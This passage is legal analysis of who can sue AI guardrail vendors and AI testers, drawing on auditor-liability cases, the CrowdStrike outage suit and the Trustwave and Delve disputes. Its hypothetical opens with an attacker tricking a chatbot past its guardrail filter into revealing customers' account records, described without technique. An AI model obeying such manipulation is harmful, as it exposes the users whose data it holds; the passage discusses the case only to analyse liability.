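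To show that CrowdStrike had caused their losses, the passengers alleged that airlines relied heavily on its software to keep flying. This hurt their case, because the court treated it as proof that the software was central to airline services. The court added that if security vendors were liable for flight disruption, they would probably charge airlines more or change their services, which would amount to indirect state regulation of airlines. The Act leaves room for claims over injuries from the way an aircraft is operated or maintained, but the passengers had not alleged any.

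On 20 May 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) without giving reasons. In June, Chiem (2026) reported in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* that the passengers had then asked the full court to rehear the case.

A guardrail vendor whose customer is an energy supplier could not use this defence, but an airline's vendor might if its filter failed in a chatbot that handled bookings. Neither court decided whether CrowdStrike owed the passengers a duty of care, the question outsiders would face in most other industries.

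### Three failures of an AI guardrail

Suppose an attacker tricks Brackwater's chatbot into revealing customers' account records, and the company spends $600,000 on investigators, notices and compensation. Its guardrail vendor disclaims all promises about performance, excludes indirect losses and caps its liability at one year's fees, or $30,000. How much Brackwater recovers depends largely on why the guardrail failed.

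**An ordinary missed attack.** The vendor tested its filter properly, but an attacker got past it by phrasing a request in a new way. Brackwater would probably recover nothing in either country. The vendor did not promise to catch every attack, and missing one does not prove carelessness. The cap would not matter because there would be no liability to limit.

**An untested update.** The vendor sends every customer a new version of its filter without running it once. A typing error switches the filter off for nine hours, and the attack succeeds in that time. In the United States, Brackwater would plead gross negligence and cite the alarm cases. It would have to identify a duty that the vendor owed it outside the contract, and the vendor would try to show that it had taken at least some care. The vendor would also ask why Brackwater had no second safeguard, much as CrowdStrike has criticised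 Delta's systems.

Even a decent argument may not be worth the cost of a trial. Suppose Brackwater has a 30% chance of defeating the cap and recovering its full $600,000, and will otherwise get $30,000. Its expected recovery is $201,000, which legal fees could easily use up. If Delta's cap were $5 million, by contrast, even a 10% chance of recovering $500 million would give it an expected recovery of $54.5 million. Small buyers may therefore have to accept a cap that a large buyer could afford to challenge.

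In England the missing test would help Brackwater prove negligence but would not make the cap any less reasonable, because the court judges reasonableness by the circumstances when the parties signed. Brackwater would do better to show that the vendor had ample insurance and refused to negotiate. If the cap then failed, Brackwater could recover its full loss by proving ordinary negligence, subject to the separate exclusion of indirect losses.

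**A knowingly false accuracy figure.** The vendor's sales presentation claims that the filter catches 95% of attacks, but the vendor's own undisclosed tests show 71%. This is Brackwater's strongest case. In California and England, the vendor could not use its liability cap against a fraud claim, and lying to win a contract is a wrong separate from breaking it. But in Georgia, a buyer that keeps the contract in force, with its entire-agreement clause, may be unable to rely on what the salesperson said, so it may need to cancel promptly once it discovers the lie.

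Brackwater would have to prove that the vendor knew the figure was false, that Brackwater relied on it, and that the lie caused its loss. The vendor would say that even a 95% filter might have missed this attack. Out of 100 attacks, the advertised filter would miss 5 and the real one misses 29. If those 5 are among the 29, the advertised filter would have stopped the other 24, or 83% of the attacks that got through. A filter that worked as advertised would then, more likely than not, have prevented the loss. Brackwater could also argue that it would never have launched the chatbot with a 71% filter.

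The hardest part is finding out about the 71% figure, because the vendor holds the test results and a buyer normally sees them only after suing. Brackwater can prepare by keeping the sales presentation and, before signing, asking the vendor to confirm in writing that it knows of no test with materially worse results.

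## Who outside the contract may rely on an assurance report

Brackwater can at least argue about the contracts it signed. An outsider who loses money because of a careless assurance report has no contract with the vendor, so it usually has to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care. Courts have spent a century deciding when weighers, accountants, surveyors and rating agencies owe that duty to people who didn't hire them. No court appears to have decided this for an AI audit, so lawyers will have to argue from the older cases.

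Vendors have good reason to worry about outsiders relying on their reports, because the liability cap in a vendor's contract with the buyer generally doesn't bind anyone else. A tester that can owe Brackwater no more than $20,000 could be liable for an outsider's entire loss.

### The bean weighers and the rubber importer

In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), New York's highest court held a firm of public weighers liable to buyers who relied on its certificate, even though the seller had hired and paid the firm. The seller, a New York company, had sold Glanzer Brothers 905 bags of beans in 1918, to be paid for by certified weight. It told the weighers who the buyers were and asked them to send the buyers a copy of the result. The weighers overstated the weight by nearly 12,000 pounds, and the buyers overpaid by $1,261.26. Cardozo wrote that the buyers' use of the certificate was the "end and aim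 of the transaction". The weighers owed the buyers care because they knew who would rely on their figure and for which payment.

Nine years later the same judge refused to extend this duty to an auditor's unknown readers. The accountants Touche, Niven had audited Fred Stern, a rubber importer, and given it 32 numbered copies of their certificate. They knew Stern would show the copies to banks and other lenders, but not which lenders or for what loans. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger by hand, and the auditors apparently never checked the entry. A finance company that had lent money in reliance on one copy won $187,576 from a jury.

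The court agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but it threw out the award. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, warned that accountants might otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The weighers had produced their certificate for one buyer and one payment, whereas Touche had produced its audit for Stern to use in its business however it liked, and lenders benefited only incidentally. Cardozo also doubted that a lender who got a certificate free, as one of many possible readers, would expect the auditor to answer for mistakes. He thought the legislature should make so large a change in the law.

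Fraud was different because the auditors, knowing that Stern would show the certificate to others, owed all of those readers a duty not to deceive them. Cardozo defined fraud to include claiming knowledge one doesn't have. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury could find that it had never checked. The auditors answered that they had sampled about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 behind the invented sales. Cardozo accepted sampling as a check on regular entries, but not as a way to find out whether a suspicious entry had any basis. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

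This part of the judgment could be important for AI testing. A tester who writes "we tested the version that customers use" without checking the version is making the kind of factual statement Cardozo had in mind. An outsider who relied on it might be able to sue for deceit, even if the tester had never heard of them. An honest but careless opinion that a chatbot was ready for launch would not support the same claim.

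### Limited groups of readers in American law

Many cases fall between one named buyer and the whole lending market. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars that summarises American common law, addressed them in 1977 in section 552 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It makes a professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business liable to people who justifiably rely on it, if they meet two conditions. They must belong to a limited group whom the professional intends to guide, or knows that the client intends to guide. They must also have relied on the information in the intended transaction or one much like it.

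In the Institute's examples, an auditor's liability depends largely on what the client tells it. Suppose an auditor agrees to report to one bank only, for a $50,000 loan. That bank fails, and the client uses the report to borrow from another bank without telling the auditor. The auditor is not liable to the second bank. If the client had said only that it wanted a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor could be liable to whichever bank made it. If the client had said nothing about its plans, the auditor would owe no duty to any lender, even if it knew that companies often show audits to lenders.

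Under a wider rule in Section 552, anyone with a public duty to supply information can be liable to everyone in the class the duty exists to protect. A job applicant might try to use this rule against the auditor of a hiring tool in New York City, where employers must publish a summary of their bias audits. The applicant would have difficulty because the city places the duty on the employer, not the auditor.

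Most American states follow some version of section 552, but New York is stricter. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), its highest court set three requirements. The accountants must have known that the client would use their report for a particular purpose, and that a known party would rely on it for that purpose. They must also have done something that linked them to that party and showed they understood it would rely on the report. The lenders in *Credit Alliance* failed because they had not alleged any dealings with the auditors. In a companion case, the bank's claim could proceed because the accountants had repeatedly spoken with the bank while it was lending to their client.

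New Jersey's supreme court adopted a broader rule in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). It held that auditors owed a duty of care to any reader they could reasonably foresee, if the reader got the audit from the client for a proper business purpose. The state's legislature narrowed the rule in 1995.

California's courts also experimented with foreseeability until the state's supreme court rejected it in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Osborne, an early maker of portable computers, had reported a $69,000 operating profit for 1982, and Arthur Young had approved the accounts. According to the investors' expert, Osborne had lost more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983. The court held that an auditor owes a general duty to work carefully only to its client. Outsiders within section 552's limited group can sue over a careless false statement in the report, and a wider group can sue for fraud.

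The court gave three main reasons in Bily. The client controls the accounts and bears the most responsibility for them, so making the auditor pay every investor could put its liability out of all proportion to its fault. Investors and lenders can protect themselves by doing their own checks or by paying for a report addressed to them. The court also doubted that more lawsuits would improve audits, since auditors might instead charge more or turn away risky clients. All three reasons apply to an AI tester whose report goes to a large company's procurement team, but the second is much weaker for a household deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

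### Caparo and the English rule

English courts accepted a duty of this kind in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had placed orders for a client, Easipower, and was itself liable for the cost. The agency asked Easipower's bank, Heller, through its own bank whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller gave favourable references but marked them "without responsibility". Easipower failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that someone who gives a reference can owe a duty of care to a person they have no contract with, but it found for Heller because of the disclaimer.

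The House of Lords set the limits of this duty for auditors in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Touche Ross had audited Fidelity, a listed maker of electrical equipment. Caparo said it had relied on the accounts when it bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over, and that they showed a profit of £1.3 million instead of a loss of more than £400,000. It argued that the auditors should have expected a takeover bid because Fidelity's share price had fallen from 143p to 75p in about a month and the company needed money. The Lords assumed these facts were true but still held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty.

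Lord Bridge gave the leading explanation of when someone outside the contract may rely on an expert's statement (full law report in Go Legal's *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman*, 2023). The expert must know that the statement will reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or type of transaction. The expert must also know that the claimant is very likely to rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead. It is not enough that a stranger might foreseeably find the statement useful. English courts also ask whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Caparo's existing shareholding did not help its claim, because auditors report to shareholders to help them supervise the directors, not to help them choose investments.

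The duty is also limited to the decision the expert had in mind. Lord Bridge adopted the reasoning of a 1951 dissent by Lord Denning, in a case where accountants had gone through a company's accounts with a potential investor. The investor put in £2,000 and later another £200. Denning would have held the accountants liable for the £2,000, because they knew he needed the accounts for that decision, but not for the £200. An AI tester who advised a customer on whether to use a chatbot for answering questions might likewise not be liable for losses from refunds the customer later let the chatbot approve.

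The table compares how the rules would probably treat three readers of an AI test report if it carried no disclaimer.

| Rule | A named customer to whom the tester sends the report | An unnamed customer, when the tester knows its client is bidding for one contract of that kind | A stranger who finds the report online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Alliance (New York) | Duty, if the tester's conduct shows that it understood the customer would rely | No duty | No duty |
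| Section 552 (most US states) | Duty | Probably a duty | No duty |
| Bily (California) | Duty, but only for careless false statements | Probably the same limited duty | No duty |
| Caparo (England) | Duty | Possibly a duty, if the bidding process identifies a class | No duty |
| Rosenblum (New Jersey, until 1995) | Duty | Duty | Duty only if the client supplied the report for a proper business purpose |

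### What a disclaimer does to an outsider's claim

A disclaimer works against an outsider by making a duty harder to establish, not as a contract term. *Banker’s Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes Lord Devlin's description of the responsibility in Hedley Byrne as one "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". Someone who says plainly that they accept no responsibility has not undertaken any. Skrine's *Mind Your Words* summarises Lord Reid's view that a person whose skill others are relying on can stay silent, answer with a clear warning that they take no responsibility, or answer without one. Only the last normally creates a duty. American courts reach similar results by asking whether the reader was justified in relying on a statement that came with such a warning.

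A disclaimer can protect an expert even against a claim by an outsider whom the expert expected to read the report. In *Barclays Bank v. Grant Thornton* (2015), a hotel group's loan agreement required it to give the bank audited accounts, and Grant Thornton prepared two reports for that purpose. Each report said that the auditors accepted responsibility only to the company and its directors. The group collapsed, and Barclays claimed about £45 million. The High Court dismissed the claim without a full trial. The judge thought a sophisticated bank would be expected to read a short report and notice its prominent disclaimer. Barclays could also have asked the auditors to accept a duty to it. The disclaimer passed the reasonableness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Act, which covers notices to outsiders as well as contract terms.

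In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held a surveyor liable to a house buyer despite a disclaimer, which it found unreasonable. Mrs Smith's mortgage lender had commissioned a valuation from the surveyor, who didn't check whether the chimneys still had proper support after someone had removed the structure below them. One later fell through the roof. The Lords noted that the surveyor knew Mrs Smith would probably rely on the valuation, that she had in effect paid for it, and that a second survey would have been a heavy expense for someone buying a modest house. Surveyors could also insure against such claims and spread the cost over many buyers. Lord Griffiths suggested that the answer might differ for a factory or an expensive house, whose buyer could more easily pay for separate advice.

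The nearest precedent for an AI certificate may be an Australian case about credit ratings, *ABN AMRO v. Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). The bank ABN AMRO created complicated notes and paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's to rate them. The agency gave them its top grade, AAA, using the bank's figure for market volatility, an important input, when it should have worked out its own. Local councils bought the notes and lost about nine-tenths of their money. The Full Federal Court held that the agency owed a duty to the councils as members of a class of potential investors, although it had no contract with them and didn't know their names.

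Standard & Poor's had warned that a rating was not a recommendation to buy and that investors should make their own assessment. The court did not think these warnings removed the duty. The agency knew that the bank wanted the rating in order to sell the notes, and that buyers could not realistically redo the modelling behind it.

A company that sells certificates for AI vendors to show their customers is in a similar position. Those customers see little more than a pass, and the company may have told them in its marketing that they can trust it. A disclaimer telling them to make their own assessment is then less convincing than it would be on a full test report they could check. An English court might still follow Caparo and find the class of readers too broad to be owed a duty of care.

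American rating agencies have often argued in their defence that the constitutional right to free speech protects published ratings. This defence is weaker when only selected investors see the rating. In 2014 a California appeals court let the state pension fund CalPERS proceed with its lawsuit against Moody's and Standard & Poor's over ratings of privately offered investments, and both agencies later settled.

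### The Bannerman wording

Most British company audit reports now carry a disclaimer to outsiders because of a Scottish case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002). The bank had lent money to a company called APC on terms that required it to send the bank audited accounts. The auditors learned of these terms during the audit. When APC failed, the bank claimed more than £13 million from the auditors, alleging that they had carelessly missed a fraud. The auditors asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that they had never intended the bank to rely on their work.

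Lord Macfadyen refused to dismiss the bank's claim against the auditors. He held that they could owe the bank a duty of care simply because they knew it would get the accounts and rely on them for its lending. He also counted it against the auditors that they had known this and had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2005. Neither court decided whether the audit had been careless.

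In January 2003 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales responded by recommending a standard paragraph for auditors. In it, they state that they report only to the company's members as a body, for the purpose the Companies Act requires, and that they "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and those members. Barclays lost its case because of a version of this wording. The accountancy body ACCA has discouraged auditors from including the paragraph routinely, arguing that it could devalue the audit report.

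Many AI testers will copy this paragraph, which costs them nothing, but they should be careful about also listing who may use a report, as accountants do. A prospective customer of ANS Group, for example, could cite the list in the company's SOC 2 report as evidence that the customer belonged to the limited group the auditor meant to guide. The auditor would reply that letting someone read a report does not mean accepting liability to them. A tester that wants to use that argument should state this in the report.

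An outsider with bargaining power can ask for a reliance letter, in which the expert agrees that the outsider may rely on the report, usually for an extra fee and with liability limited to an agreed cap. Lenders and company buyers often get such letters from accountants and surveyors. If an AI tester refuses to write one, a careful customer should assume that it will have no claim against the tester. Some experts instead show the report only to outsiders who first sign a release giving up any claim over it.

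### Investors' claims under securities law

Investors in American public companies can also sue auditors under securities statutes. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over a false statement in audited accounts in a company's offering documents. They don't have to prove that the auditor owed them a duty of care or was careless, although the auditor can escape liability by proving that it investigated reasonably. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Both statutes void any term that makes an investor give up these rights in advance, so the Bannerman wording would do little to block such claims.

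The fraud claim is the harder of the two to prove because the investor must show that the auditor knew of the falsehood or was deliberately reckless. In December 2025, a federal judge in Delaware let investors sue BDO over its audit of a company that went public through a merger. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025) explains that the judge treated the audit report as a statement of opinion, which is usually hard to attack as false. But the investors alleged that BDO knew which transactions the auditing standards required it to examine and didn't examine them properly. If so, the judge reasoned, BDO may not have sincerely believed its opinion.

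In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* (2026), allowed a similar claim against KPMG, the auditor of Silicon Valley Bank. A bank can avoid deducting market losses on bonds from its reported capital if it intends and is able to hold the bonds to maturity. Silicon Valley Bank increased its bonds in this category from about $16 billion to $98 billion in 2021. By the end of 2022 unrealised losses on these bonds exceeded $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's shareholders' equity. The bank failed in March 2023.

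The investors allege that KPMG accepted management's assurances that the bank could hold the bonds, despite stress tests and regulators' findings that suggested otherwise. They also allege that KPMG had a motive, because the bank told it during the 2022 audit that other firms would be invited to bid for the work. KPMG allegedly responded by courting the bank's executives. Judge Noël Wise found that these allegations, if true, described an audit so deficient that it "amounted to no audit at all". Like the BDO ruling, hers decides only that the case can continue.

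The investors could not have made the fraud claim at the start. They first sued KPMG under section 11, which let them demand its documents, and added the fraud claim after receiving 1.5 million pages. Their new allegations cite 41 of KPMG's working papers. An outsider suing an AI tester might find much less, because AI testers have no general duty to keep their working papers and may, like AIDX, promise to delete them.

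These statutes will seldom help someone harmed by a chatbot, because they protect people who trade securities. They could apply to an AI audit if a developer going public cited the audit in its offering documents. Section 11 liability extends to accountants, engineers and others whose profession gives authority to what they say, if they consent to the company naming them as the source of a report. It is unsettled whether AI auditing is such a profession, and a cautious auditor would refuse consent.

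### One customer, a web page and 1,400 households

Suppose a housing association is thinking of hiring Brackwater to run an energy helpline for its tenants with the same chatbot. The association asks for the test report, and the tester sends a copy and answers the association's questions on a call. Because of a bug in the tester's scoring program, the report scores the chatbot at 97% instead of the correct 80%. The association signs the contract, the chatbot misinforms tenants, and the association spends $200,000 fixing the resulting problems.

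If the report has no disclaimer, the association has a good case under every rule in the table. The tester knew who would read the report and what decision they would use it for, and the call provides the direct link that New York requires. The association would still have to prove that the bug resulted from carelessness and that it would not have signed if it had seen the true score. If it proved both, it could claim the whole $200,000, ten times what Brackwater could recover from the same tester. The tester might then try to pass the cost to Brackwater through an indemnity.

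The tester could probably have avoided liability with a clear one-paragraph disclaimer, since the association is a business and could have asked for a reliance letter. The tester would also owe the association nothing if Brackwater had passed on the report without the tester's knowledge. Outsiders should therefore get the report from the tester itself and say in writing what they will use it for, because even a short email could decide whether the tester owes them a duty.

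Suppose Brackwater puts the report on its website, and another company reads it there and hires Brackwater. The tester may have known that the report would go online, but it could not know who would read it or what they would decide. The reader's position is close to that of Stern's lenders, and a claim against the tester would probably fail even without a disclaimer. The reader's best argument would be that the tester made a false statement of fact without knowing whether it was true.

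The position is less clear if the certifier designed its certificate for a particular audience. A procurement team that chooses an AI support agent because of its AIUC-1 certificate could argue that it belongs to an identifiable class and made the decision that the certificate was meant to inform. It would cite the Australian ratings case, and the certifier would cite Caparo. The best evidence against the certifier may be its own marketing, because a certifier that has told buyers a certificate should give them confidence will find it hard to argue that it did not expect them to rely on it.

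Brackwater's 1,400 household customers have the weakest claim, because they lost money by believing the chatbot and didn't know that a tester had examined it. A claimant doesn't always need to have read the report. In a case that the Lords decided together with Smith, a house buyer won although he never saw the valuation. He had correctly inferred from the council's mortgage offer that someone had valued the house at no less than the loan. But unlike Brackwater's customers, he knew that a professional had done the check, and he acted on that knowledge.

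An "independently tested" badge beside the chat window might have helped the households show that they relied on the testing. They would still have to persuade a court that the tester took on responsibility for every household's decision to spend money based on an answer about rebates, a topic the tester never covered. Their claim would be stronger if bad advice had injured someone.

### The argument over liability for AI auditors

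These rules leave many people with no claim against a careless AI auditor, and scholars disagree about whether legislatures should change that. The most demanding option is strict liability, under which the auditor would pay for certain losses even if it had been careful. Scholars of financial regulation have proposed versions of this, usually with a cap on liability, for auditors and other "gatekeepers" (firms that vouch for companies to investors).

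In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher argues against extending strict liability to firms that check compliance with AI laws, at least for now. A financial auditor applies established accounting principles, but researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and many AI laws are vague or changing. The public may also assume that a certificate covers far more than the narrow question the auditor examined. Under strict liability, auditors could therefore face lawsuits they had no reasonable way to defend, and they would respond with checks that cost more than they were worth.

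Langenbucher's other main concern is reputation. According to gatekeeper theory, an established audit firm has little reason to approve one client's bad accounts, since it would risk a reputation built over many clients. New AI auditors have no such reputation to lose, so they may find it rational to please whoever pays them. She concludes that strict liability would lack one of the mechanisms that support it in finance. One could instead conclude that firms with little reputation at stake need the threat of damages more, at least if they must also carry insurance.

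Langenbucher would rely on disclosure and governance instead. AI auditors would publish their methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a short certificate or score without revealing the client's confidential information. They would need accreditation and independence from clients, under rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Each client would also set up something like a company's audit committee, where developers, lawyers and board members could question the auditor's work. These measures might well produce better audits, but they would not compensate anyone who relied on a bad one.

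Farley and Lansang are more favourable to liability, although they discuss it only briefly. They think outside auditors could become an effective part of AI regulation if the law regulates their practices and exposes them to possible liability. They note that financial auditors already face claims under securities law, and expect AI auditors' responsibilities to grow as legislatures pass new AI laws and courts apply existing law. Most of their proposal concerns supervision by a public body that would certify AI auditors, inspect their work and publish the results, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accounting firms. Their example is the HireVue audit, in which a confidentiality agreement prevented the auditor, ORCAA, from answering critics who said the narrow scope of its work was misleading.

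The US NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) suggested that independent testing of AI might depend on exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to liability while protecting others, perhaps researchers. It gave no firm answer and recommended further study of how to do this.

Langenbucher's objections are strong against strict liability but weaker against liability for carelessness. A court doesn't need an agreed definition of fairness to see that a tester examined the wrong version, or counted unanswered questions as correct. The gap between what the public assumes and what the auditor checked also matters less if the only outsiders who can sue are those the auditor knowingly guided towards a particular decision. Section 552 already sets out roughly this rule, so in most of the United States the dispute is less about creating a duty than about whether an auditor should be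 able to disclaim it in a standard paragraph.

A cap would not make strict liability work well for a mass-market chatbot. Suppose a statute made Brackwater's tester liable to outsiders, whether or not it was careless, for up to ten times its fee, or $200,000. The 1,400 customers would get about $143 each towards their missing $600. The tester would risk losing ten times its fee on every job, including the ones it did properly. Brackwater caused the loss, and its customers can sue it more easily than they can sue the tester.

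The case for a duty is much stronger when one company uses a test report to win another's business. Caparo's lawyers argued in 1990 that without a duty to outsiders, auditors would rarely be liable for overly optimistic accounts, because such accounts seldom harm the company that paid for the audit. The Lords were not persuaded, but inflated AI test results also seldom harm the company that paid for the test. A supplier whose chatbot gets an undeserved 97% gains customers and has no reason to complain about the tester until one of those customers sues.

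## What happened when certified companies were breached

Companies have paid for computer security assessments for more than two decades, and criminals have later broken into some of the systems that passed. Banks, insurers and clients then tried to recover part of their losses from the assessor. Few of these disputes reached a ruling on whether the assessor had been careless, but they are the closest record of what happens when an assured AI system fails.

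### How assessors certify companies that take card payments

Companies that handle payment-card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a set of security rules backed by the major card networks. The obligation comes mainly from the networks' contracts with banks and the banks' contracts with merchants. A large merchant usually hires a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm approved by the industry's standards council, to interview staff, inspect a sample of systems and report whether the merchant meets each requirement. Small merchants mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. Approved firms also scan merchants' internet-facing systems every three months.

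Passing an assessment gives a merchant little protection after a breach. The card networks then require a forensic investigation, which often finds that the merchant was violating some part of the standard. Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, said in 2009 that no hacked company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. An assessor can nearly always reply that the client complied on the day of the assessment and fell out of compliance later.

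### Three suits against Trustwave

Target, the US retailer, passed its card assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it, and the banks that had issued the cards had to replace them and refund fraudulent purchases. In March 2014 Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave, a Chicago security company, in federal court. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems on 20 September and found no vulnerabilities, and that it was monitoring the network 24 hours a day when the attack happened. They argued that Target had handed its security over to Trustwave, which did the work negligently.

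The banks had no contract with Trustwave, so no liability cap bound them, but they also didn't know exactly what Trustwave had agreed to do. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, replied publicly that Target had not outsourced its security to Trustwave and that Trustwave did not monitor its network. Both banks withdrew their claims within about a week, and the court never ruled on them. A group of banks later sued Target without naming Trustwave, and in 2015 Target agreed to pay them up to $39.4 million.

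In October 2013, after customers reported fraud on their cards, the Las Vegas casino operator Affinity Gaming hired Trustwave to find out how attackers had got into its systems and to stop them. The breach exposed the cards of up to 300,000 customers. According to Affinity, Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach, but another security firm, Mandiant, found the following year that the attackers still had access. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had looked at only a small part of its systems.

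Affinity sued Trustwave in Nevada in December 2015. Its claims included breach of contract, fraud and gross negligence. Fraud and gross negligence claims have the best chance of getting past a contractual limit on liability. Affinity was in a stronger position than Target's banks because it had hired Trustwave itself and could identify a specific statement that it said was false. Trustwave denied the allegations. No court appears to have finally ruled on whether Trustwave's investigation was careless.

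The largest of the three disputes concerned Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants. Trustwave had certified Heartland as compliant, but in January 2009 Heartland disclosed that attackers had stolen data on what turned out to be more than 100 million cards. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, later called its assessors' audits "of no value whatsoever". Heartland did not sue Trustwave, but two of its insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued in an Illinois court in 2018. They put Heartland's losses at about $148 million and sought to recover the $30 million they had paid towards those losses. They alleged negligence and breach of contract, and cited a finding by Visa that Trustwave should not have certified Heartland.

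An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation. The insurer gets no better rights than the customer had, so any liability cap or missed deadline that would have defeated Heartland's claim would defeat the insurers' claim too. Trustwave called the suit meritless, pointing out that the work was about ten years old and that Heartland had never made such a claim. It also asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed nothing. No court appears to have decided whether Trustwave assessed Heartland carelessly.

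### What the leaked Delve drafts contained

In these three disputes, the assessor had done at least some work. Delve, a compliance-software company, faces allegations that no independent party checked many of its customers at all. The allegations come mainly from a former client writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*. Delve denies them, and no court or regulator appears to have made a finding on them.

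In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that anyone with the link could open a spreadsheet of their confidential draft audit reports. DeepDelver, who worked for one of those customers, and people at other client companies analysed the files and published the results in March 2026. They counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

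DeepDelver searched the 494 SOC 2 reports for typical sentences. One about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. Nobody independent appears to have confirmed these counts, although DeepDelver published the files so that others could check them.

Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, because small software companies often run similar systems and an honest compliance platform would give them similar text. A much more damaging allegation is that the drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the auditor had anything to examine. According to DeepDelver, some files already included the auditor's opinion, tests and results when the client had not yet supplied its signature, company description or network diagram. Every draft also carried the licence number of an audit firm, Accorp.

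Some of those results are hard to believe. All 259 Type 2 reports in the leak said that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left during the review period. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during that period, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than one in 500,000. All 259 also reported no significant change in key staff.

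Delve could answer that this was placeholder text in unfinished drafts, which the auditor was meant to check and correct before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the drafts essentially unchanged. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts would test that allegation, as would reviewing the auditors' working papers, which should show what evidence they examined and when.

DeepDelver also describes being a customer of Delve. The platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. Delve dropped its price from $15,000 to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.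 DeepDelver says the customer received an automated scan instead of the test.

### How Delve and the accountants responded

After the December email, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the email's claims were false and that their audit reports remained valid. He acknowledged that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports. In a later blog post, which Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes, Delve said "We have never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the final reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that on 3 April 2026 Kaushik and co-founder Selin Kocalar called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory.

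Delve's point about signatures matters legally but doesn't answer the main allegation. If the auditors reviewed the evidence and reached their own conclusions, Delve only supplied software and templates, much as its contract describes. But if they signed conclusions that Delve had written, Delve in effect did the auditor's job without being independent, and a claimant could argue that it helped make the false statements in the reports, whoever signed them.

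DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went through Accorp or another firm, Gradient, and that both operated mainly from India behind nominal American offices. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) repeats the allegation, and neither its account nor The Tech's includes a response from either firm. Captain Compliance sells privacy software and earns referrals for one of Delve's competitors, so its harsher conclusions warrant some caution.

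The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards govern SOC 2 reports, says in a notice on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymously published allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name Delve, but the description fits. The AICPA says it will act against members if it finds that auditors fell short of professional standards, lacked a licence or avoided peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. It can't discipline software companies, because they aren't members.

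The AICPA has also tightened peer review for SOC 2 work in general. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who suspects a problem will often compare the reports from about five of a firm's SOC 2 jobs, chosen from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor them to each client, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it falls materially short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its finished audits. Starting on 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work.

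Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026), published before DeepDelver's article, quotes a warning that certified accountants can also be liable for false claims a third party makes on their behalf, if they endorsed the claims by what they did or failed to do. An audit firm that takes hundreds of referrals from a platform advertising compliance in days should therefore check the claims on that platform's website.

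### What a doubtful certificate does to the company that holds it

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates are flawed, the liability may sit with the companies that relied on them. Part of the reason is that a SOC 2 report includes, before the auditor's tests, a signed statement by the client's managers that the description of their system is accurate. If the description came from a template and is wrong, the client has made a false statement to everyone who receives the report.

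In DeepDelver's account, a company using Delve adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Delve's software then used those policies to answer customers' security questionnaires, and some answers described tests that had never happened. The company noticed and said nothing. A customer that signed because of those answers could sue the company for misrepresentation, and the company would find it hard to argue that Delve had deceived it about facts it already knew.

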